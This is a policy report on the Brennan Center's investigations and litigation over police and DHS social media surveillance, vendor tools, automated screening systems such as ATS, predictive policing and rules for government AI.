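Some of the pages concern the cards that Los Angeles police officers fill out about people they stop or question. In May 2015, Chief Charlie Beck told officers to record people's social media and email accounts on the cards. His successor, Michel Moore, told officers in 2020 that supervisors would check that the cards were complete. Fox News reported that the center reviewed the cards used in 40 other cities and found no place for social media accounts on any of them.

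The LAPD (2021) replied that handles can be "critical pieces of contact information" because people now use social media as often as they call or text. That is true of some witnesses, but the department told the center that it didn't track how many cards officers filled out or how many people the cards covered, so it had little basis for judging whether the practice was worthwhile. It said it was updating its policy on the cards for the city's Police Commission.

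Other pages cover the LAPD's trial of software from Voyager Labs from July to November 2019. The company claimed the software could measure how strongly people held their beliefs from their posts and online friends. One of its case studies dealt with Adam Alsahli, who attacked a naval air station in Texas in 2020. The software rated his ties to Islamic extremism "orange," on a scale from green to red, after analyzing posts with Islamic themes and signs of pride in his Arab heritage. In a second case study, the company examined nearly 4,000 Facebook friends of a Muslim Brotherhood activist. When it found no extremist threats among them, it examined their friends.

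The Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021) objects that millions of harmless people post about Islam or write in Arabic, and that holding extreme views is not a crime. Voyager also already knew about Alsahli's attack when it analyzed him. To show that the rating was useful, the company would have needed to run the software on many people without knowing which were dangerous, and then count the harmless people it rated orange.

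However, a sales pitch is poor evidence of what police did. LAPD staff asked Voyager not to switch on a feature that tracked changes to a profile because it came too close to "active monitoring". The department wanted to buy the product but cited budget shortfalls in 2020.

The evidence from another trial is stronger because the center obtained the data. In October and November 2020, a tool called ABTShield sent the LAPD about 70,000 tweets a day, almost 2 million in all. The department had chosen topics that included civil unrest, white nationalism and American policing, and had the tool follow at least three accounts, two belonging to antifascist groups and one that posted updates about protests. In 2021, the LAPD used a federal counterterrorism grant to buy Media Sonar, a tool that builds profiles of people's online presence. The department told the center that it had never audited its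 social media monitoring.

The clearest consequence was a lawsuit that Facebook's owner, Meta, filed against Voyager in January 2023, relying heavily on the Los Angeles records. Meta accused Voyager of creating 55,000 fake accounts and collecting information from about 1.2 million profiles, according to a Truthout article by the program's staff.

### Protest alerts in Washington, and Boston's missing policy

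In March 2022, the program and Data for Black Lives, a group of activists and scientists, sued the city of Washington. They eventually obtained more than 160,000 documents, totaling almost 750,000 pages. The city agreed to pay $400,000 in legal fees, according to MLRC's *Court Orders D.C. Police to Produce Thousands of Records* (2024).

The enormous page count can be misleading. Truthout reports that the documents included 160,000 email alerts from Dataminr, sent between June 2020 and May 2022, so nearly all the documents must be automated messages from one vendor. Dataminr warned police about planned demonstrations and followed protesters' movements. One alert included the profile of a recent college graduate with fewer than 100 followers who had shared an update about a protest.

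Emails show that in 2015 the vendor Babel Street sent the city's homeland security agency a list of people who had been present during protests against police brutality in both Baltimore and Ferguson, Missouri. The list also named people connected to them who had been in neither place. Those listed included a veteran, a student and a public school teacher. An analyst passed the list to the police. The records don't show why the company chose these people or what the police did with their names.

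Washington, D.C., bought 50 Dataminr licenses for about $200,000 in 2020. Four days after George Floyd's murder, the city's chief data officer wrote that access would be "very handy" if large protests came to Washington, StateScoop reported in *Over decade of Washington, D.C., protests, police scanned social media for 'disrupters'*. Police have a legitimate need to estimate crowd sizes so they can close streets, but listing who attended demonstrations in other cities doesn't serve that purpose. The Washington police did not respond to StateScoop's request for comment.

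Boston's police records took the longest to obtain. The Brennan Center (2026) published more than 1,000 pages of them in May 2026, more than six years after its request. Analysts at the Boston police's intelligence center use online aliases mainly to watch people, but they may also befriend or message them. They don't have to document their continuing use of an alias, and the center keeps no central audit trail. A police unit that deals with youth violence tells officers to monitor the relatives and associates of gang members, even when nobody suspects them of anything. The department began drafting a social media policy in February 2022 and still hasn't finished it.

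In its 2024 principles for police, the Brennan Center accepts that targeted use of social media can be "both appropriate and productive". A public post that makes a specific, credible threat can justify opening an investigation, and officers with a properly grounded investigation may reasonably monitor a suspect's posts. The Just Security article would also allow police to look online before public events to decide what resources they need, if they can document a credible safety concern. It would require a warrant or a similar safeguard for undercover accounts, which would rule out much of what police in Boston and officers at DHS now do on their own authority.

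### Oversight in New York

The program also sought a permanent overseer for the New York Police Department (NYPD). In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that the department was mapping Muslim neighborhoods and sending informants into mosques. Patel proposed in 2012 that the city create an inspector general for the police, and the City Council did so in 2013, overriding Mayor Michael Bloomberg's veto. The inspector general can investigate the department's practices and publish recommendations, but can't order the police to follow them.

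The program then campaigned for the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which New York City adopted in 2020. The act requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology that explains what the technology can do, how officers may use it, and how long they keep the data. The public can comment on drafts, and the inspector general audits compliance. Police officials had objected that the disclosures would help criminals and terrorists evade detection. Detailing a tool's weaknesses might do that, but DHS, which also does counterterrorism work, has published privacy impact assessments for years.

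Even with the act in place, the NYPD disclosed little about its monitoring of social media. It gave the program a partial response in July 2021 and a few more documents that November, but nothing after that. The program sued in November 2023. The program had cited the case of Jelani Henry, whom New York police arrested for attempted murder largely because of his online links to members of a local crew that included his brother. He spent two years in jail on Rikers Island before prosecutors dropped the case.

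In 2022, the inspector general found that the NYPD had largely met the POST Act's minimum requirements, but that its policies were too general to support a full audit. The department had grouped different technologies under a single policy and had not named the outside agencies that could receive its data. The City Council amended the law in 2025 to require separate policies for distinct technologies and more detail about data sharing, and to make the department give the inspector general a list of its tools. The council still cannot vote on whether the police may acquire a particular tool, a power that lawmakers in Seattle and Oakland gave themselves.

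## Automated analysis and merged databases

In July 2017, ICE invited technology companies to an "Industry Day" to discuss software that would vet foreigners automatically, a project it called the Extreme Vetting Initiative. Analysts were doing the work by hand, and ICE wanted an "overarching vetting" system that could gather the data and make "determinations via automation", according to ICE documents quoted in The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's Extreme Vetting* (2017). The software would search news sites, blogs, academic websites and social media, and keep checking people after they arrived.

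The criteria came from President Trump's first travel ban. Sharma (2019) writes in *The National Vetting Enterprise* that the order called for judging whether an applicant would become a "positively contributing" member of society, could serve the "national interest", or intended to commit a crime or terrorist act. ICE also wanted at least 10,000 investigative leads a year.

Levinson-Waldman and Alvaro Bedoya, who then ran Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, organized the opposition. On November 16, 2017, they released two letters to DHS. Fifty-four experts in computing and automated decisions signed one, as The Intercept's *Trump's Extreme Vetting Software Will Discriminate Against Immigrants* (2017) reported. The other came from 56 civil society groups, including the Brennan Center (2017).

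The experts wrote that no computational method could measure these traits reliably or objectively. Machine learning software usually learns from examples that people have labeled. Engineers can train a spam filter because users have marked millions of messages as spam, but nobody has a set of immigrants correctly labeled as contributing or not contributing to society. A developer would have to substitute something measurable, such as income or criticism of the government. The experts warned that the result could single out groups of immigrants "under a veneer of objectivity" (as quoted in The Register, 2017). The civil society groups also objected to the target of 10,000 leads, which set the number of people to flag before anyone knew how many should be flagged.

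In May 2018, ICE dropped the machine learning requirement. A spokeswoman said the project had "shifted from a technology-based contract to a labor contract", according to IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request*. General Dynamics won the new contract, worth $113 million, to supply about 180 analysts to screen the social media of people DHS had already identified as leads.

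Levinson-Waldman called the abandoned algorithm "shockingly misguided" in the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018). Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that DHS and ICE had "agreed with us" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018)). But as Sharma points out, ICE never acknowledged the critics' concerns and said only that it could find no "out of the box" product that was good enough. The campaign probably made the plan politically riskier, but ICE's stated reason for abandoning it would no longer apply once a company offered a better product.

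### How the Automated Targeting System flags travelers

CBP has long used automated analysis more narrowly, through the Automated Targeting System. After the attacks of September 2001, the government authorized the system to screen cargo, and DHS soon extended it to passengers. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) calls it "a decision support tool" that compares travelers with law enforcement and intelligence data.

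The system holds airline and border crossing records, visa and visa waiver applications, vehicle registrations, criminal records, the terrorist watch list and data from phones that officers have searched. It also holds social media information, some of which appears to come from commercial vendors. CBP staff write rules that describe patterns they consider suspicious. *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023) gives a plausible example. If intelligence suggested that people who had spent time in a certain region were more dangerous, CBP could write a rule that flagged travel there. An analyst would then look up more records on each person who matched, and could tell officers to question them on arrival.

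A match can lead to a luggage search or hours of questions, and the results help decide who gets a boarding pass. US citizens go through the same checks. ICE also uses the system to rank people who may have overstayed their visas, so a risk assessment can affect whom the agency looks for first.

The Privacy Act generally requires an agency to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete if it uses them to make decisions about people. DHS exempted the Automated Targeting System from that requirement. Agencies usually justify such exemptions by saying that investigators can't know in advance which details will turn out to be true or useful. That justification is reasonable for a tip in a criminal case, but much less so for a system that assesses every traveler.

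The underlying files often contain errors. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general found errors or inconsistencies in nearly 40 percent of the watch list records it examined. In 2014, a federal judge found that officials had mistakenly put a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford on the No Fly List, and that the error had spread to other databases and left her without a visa.

The system can also take in records of political activity. In February 2017, CBP officers in San Francisco questioned Aaron Gach, an artist whose work criticizes police surveillance, when he returned from an exhibition in Belgium. They asked about his art and his contacts abroad, and would not let him go until he unlocked his phone. The special teams that carry out such interviews send their findings to CBP's targeting center, and the information then goes into the Automated Targeting System.

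DHS has never published a systematic evaluation of how well the system works, so Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez read all 14 data-mining reports that DHS had published for Congress. They found 29 cases in which the system had helped officers identify someone they then arrested or turned away. Only nine began with a risk assessment. One of the nine involved a possible associate of someone on the watch list, and the rest involved drug trafficking and doctored travel documents.

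Twenty-nine successes are very few out of what were presumably tens of millions of checks, but DHS chose these cases as illustrations and may have had many more. A former DHS official quoted in the report said that the rules for passengers worked better than random inspection, "but not always by much". DHS could show how well the rules work by publishing how many people each rule flags and what officers find when they stop those people.

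### What better software can and cannot fix

In 2019, Patel and colleagues argued that software could not read social media well enough to judge people. The best text analysis tools were about 80 percent accurate, and the top-rated ones generally scored between 70 and 75 percent. One tool labeled an English post containing the words "my phone finna die" as Danish, with 99.9 percent confidence.

The 2019 error rates are no longer a good argument against automated screening, because today's language models interpret slang, dialect and irony far better, in many more languages, and can use the context of a whole conversation.

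Even better software couldn't interpret some posts, though, because no reader could tell from them what the person meant. The Brennan Center and its allies gave the example of someone who clicks "love" on an article about the FBI encouraging young Muslims to make statements supporting the Islamic State. The click might express approval of the FBI, thanks for the article or sympathy for a friend whose family had experienced this.

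A very capable model cannot supply the missing definition of a "national security" concern. It would apply whatever instruction it received, including a bad one, more consistently and to far more people.

Staff in the USCIS pilots struggled to match social media accounts to people, and this problem also remains because DHS buys databases in which nobody has confirmed who owns each profile. If a stranger's posts are attributed to a traveler, the report on that traveler will be false even if the posts are interpreted correctly.

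The rarity of terrorism, which Levinson-Waldman raised in 2013, causes the most errors. In a hypothetical year, 15 million people apply for visas, 150 of them are real threats, and a tool correctly classifies 99 percent of both the threats and the harmless applicants. It would flag about 149 of the 150 threats, along with 1 percent of everyone else, or about 150,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

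Higher accuracy would help a great deal. At 99.99 percent, the same tool would wrongly flag about 1,500 people, or ten for every real threat. But it is hard to prove that any tool is that accurate. Real attackers are so few that DHS has little data to test one on, and it rarely learns whether someone it refused would have done any harm.

The harm from a false flag also depends on what officers do with it. If a careful analyst spent an hour reviewing each of the 150,000 wrong flags, about 75 full-time staff could handle them, and the applicants might never notice. If officers refused a visa after every flag, they would wrongly refuse 150,000 people to stop 149. The rarity argument is therefore much stronger against using software to decide applications than against using it to choose which files analysts read next. It is also weaker for drug smuggling and forged documents, which are more common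 than terrorism and account for eight of the nine reported cases that began with a risk assessment.

### New York's predictive policing records

Police departments use similar methods to predict where crime will happen. In June 2016, the program asked the NYPD for records of its predictive policing software, after purchase orders showed that the city had paid the data analysis company Palantir more than $2.5 million since 2012. The department refused to release anything, and the Brennan Center sued that December. Its lawyers told the court they were concerned that police might use predictions to help justify stops, searches and arrests.

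The NYPD then disclosed that it didn't use Palantir for predictions. It had tested products from Azavea, KeyStats and PredPol before building its own. The department argued that anyone who knew how the model weighted its variables could reproduce its predictions from public data and work out where officers would be. It also said companies would stop offering it products if it released their test results.

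The program dropped its request for the code and asked for the model's past predictions and the crime data behind them. In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), Judge Barbara Jaffe of the New York Supreme Court ordered the department to hand over the predictions, its emails with the vendors and the notes of the official who had designed the model. She found the warning about vendors "fatally speculative" and noted that the department had offered no expert evidence of a security risk. But she denied the request for the crime data because the program had made it too late in the case.

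The department released about 2,600 pages between November 2018 and April 2019, nearly three years after the original request. They included maps of the model's predictions but not the crime data behind them. The program's main concern is that a model trained on past policing sends officers back to the neighborhoods they already watched most heavily. The crime data would have been more useful for examining this, because the maps showed where the model predicted crime but not what the predictions were based on.

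The lawsuit also revealed that the department had no privacy or use policy for predictive policing. The Intercept (2018) reported that when the program asked for one, the NYPD supplied a nine-year-old policy for its Domain Awareness System, a citywide network that includes cameras and gunshot detectors. The POST Act now requires such policies.

### Data fusion on the road

More recently, the program has turned to data fusion, the merging of separate sources into one searchable system. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson's *The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing* (2025) warns that AI magnifies bias and errors and encourages police to collect data in bulk. According to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), hundreds of departments now combine their data in "real-time crime centers," many of which use AI software. Police say the centers help them find missing children and check a dangerous scene before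 an officer arrives. A department could have these benefits without keeping a searchable history of everyone else.

Combining data can also make people look suspicious when no single source would. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the Border Patrol scans its license plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to pull over. In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged. By September 2026, Border Patrol units were also analyzing Americans' financial activity and passing tips to local police, according to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's *predictive policing*.

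The drivers in those cases were not suspected of any specific crime. Police can legally stop a car for a minor traffic violation even if their real reason is something else, so a court may never learn that software chose the driver.

### ICE's new tools and the people who oppose it

Patel and Ruppert's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* (November 2025) describes a series of ICE surveillance contracts worth up to $25 million. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) gives the price of the Zignal Labs software.

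| Supplier | What ICE bought | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Facial recognition software | Up to $9.2 million |
| Zignal Labs | Social media analysis that the company says covers 8 billion posts a day | $5.7 million over five years |
| Thomson Reuters | Data that reportedly feeds an app for tracing license plates | $4.9 million |
| Paragon Solutions | Few public details; the company sells a tool for hacking phones remotely | $2 million |

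ICE is also paying millions to Penlink, whose software combines social media with phone location data to build "day-in-the-life" profiles. DHS maintains that the Supreme Court's *Carpenter* ruling, which protects phone location records, doesn't apply to data it buys from a broker.

ICE had used such tools before to find people to deport. Patel and Ruppert argue that it will now use them against its opponents, and their best evidence is officials' statements. Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, said the agency would investigate anti-ICE protesters and those who support them. "We are going to track the money," he added. The contracts allow ICE to use the software in terrorism investigations, a category that NSPM-7 had just stretched to cover some political views.

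Patel and Ruppert also examined an ICE press release that claimed an 8,000 percent rise in death threats against its officers. The release gave four examples, and they thought at most two could count as death threats. One of the others was a voicemail in which the caller hoped that ICE officers' personal details would be published. Four examples can't confirm or refute the statistic, but they show how broadly ICE interprets the word "threat".

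An administration official, asked about privacy, said the president's actions were "focused on entities and individuals engaged in organized political violence and domestic terrorism." According to ICE's privacy assessment, the agency will use the social media tools to track threats against it. Patel and Ruppert agree that ICE must investigate violence against its officers. In late 2025, they had proof that ICE owned the tools and intended to investigate protesters, but few cases in which it had used the tools to do so.

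Evidence of such use has grown since then. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that ICE has used technology developed for conflict zones to locate protesters' phones without a warrant. It also reports that agents have worn Meta's smart glasses, though its statement that they "likely" use them to identify faces is a guess.

ICE has returned to much of what it wanted in 2017. It has asked contractors about running a 24-hour social media monitoring program, in which analysts would compile a file within 30 minutes in urgent cases. The files would go into a Palantir case management system alongside license plate scans, utility records and biometrics, according to Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). ICE says it would focus on people already linked to cases or possible threats, and its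 planning documents bar contractors from creating fake profiles.

Palantir also received $30 million in April 2025 to build a platform for ICE called ImmigrationOS, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Free Press' *The AI Pipeline That Can Turn Any Innocent American Into A Suspect* reports that DHS agreed in February 2026 to buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's tools.

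### Rules for government AI

The program wants agencies to show that a screening tool works before they rely on it. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez asked for an independent investigation of the watch lists and the Automated Targeting System by people cleared to read classified files and trained in program evaluation. They wanted the investigators to define and measure success for each program, check for bias and publish the results. They also asked DHS to release its contracts for data and analysis tools.

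Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez's first choice for the job was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The Brennan Center and the American Civil Liberties Union also raised concerns about AI in counterterrorism with the board in a July 2024 letter, the *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024). In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez had suggested a special commission or a temporary inspector general as alternatives, but Congress would have to create either one.

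The program also supports narrower exemptions for national security and public inventories of the AI that agencies use. The White House budget office's rules of March 2024 met some of these demands. Agencies had to list their uses of AI in a public inventory. When AI affected people's rights, they also had to test it under realistic conditions, have an office that had not built it review the results, look for discrimination, and tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them. Agencies were supposed to stop using any tool that did not comply by December 2024 unless they had an extension or a waiver.

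The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025. The new version kept the inventories, testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal, and gave agencies another year to comply. It dropped the specific duties to check for discrimination and to notify people, and someone who doesn't know that software flagged them will find it hard to appeal.

Both versions left reviews to the agencies themselves and let an agency's chief AI officer waive the requirements. Both also exempted national security systems, a legal category that includes classified and intelligence systems, where the public has the least information. Neither applied to city or state police.
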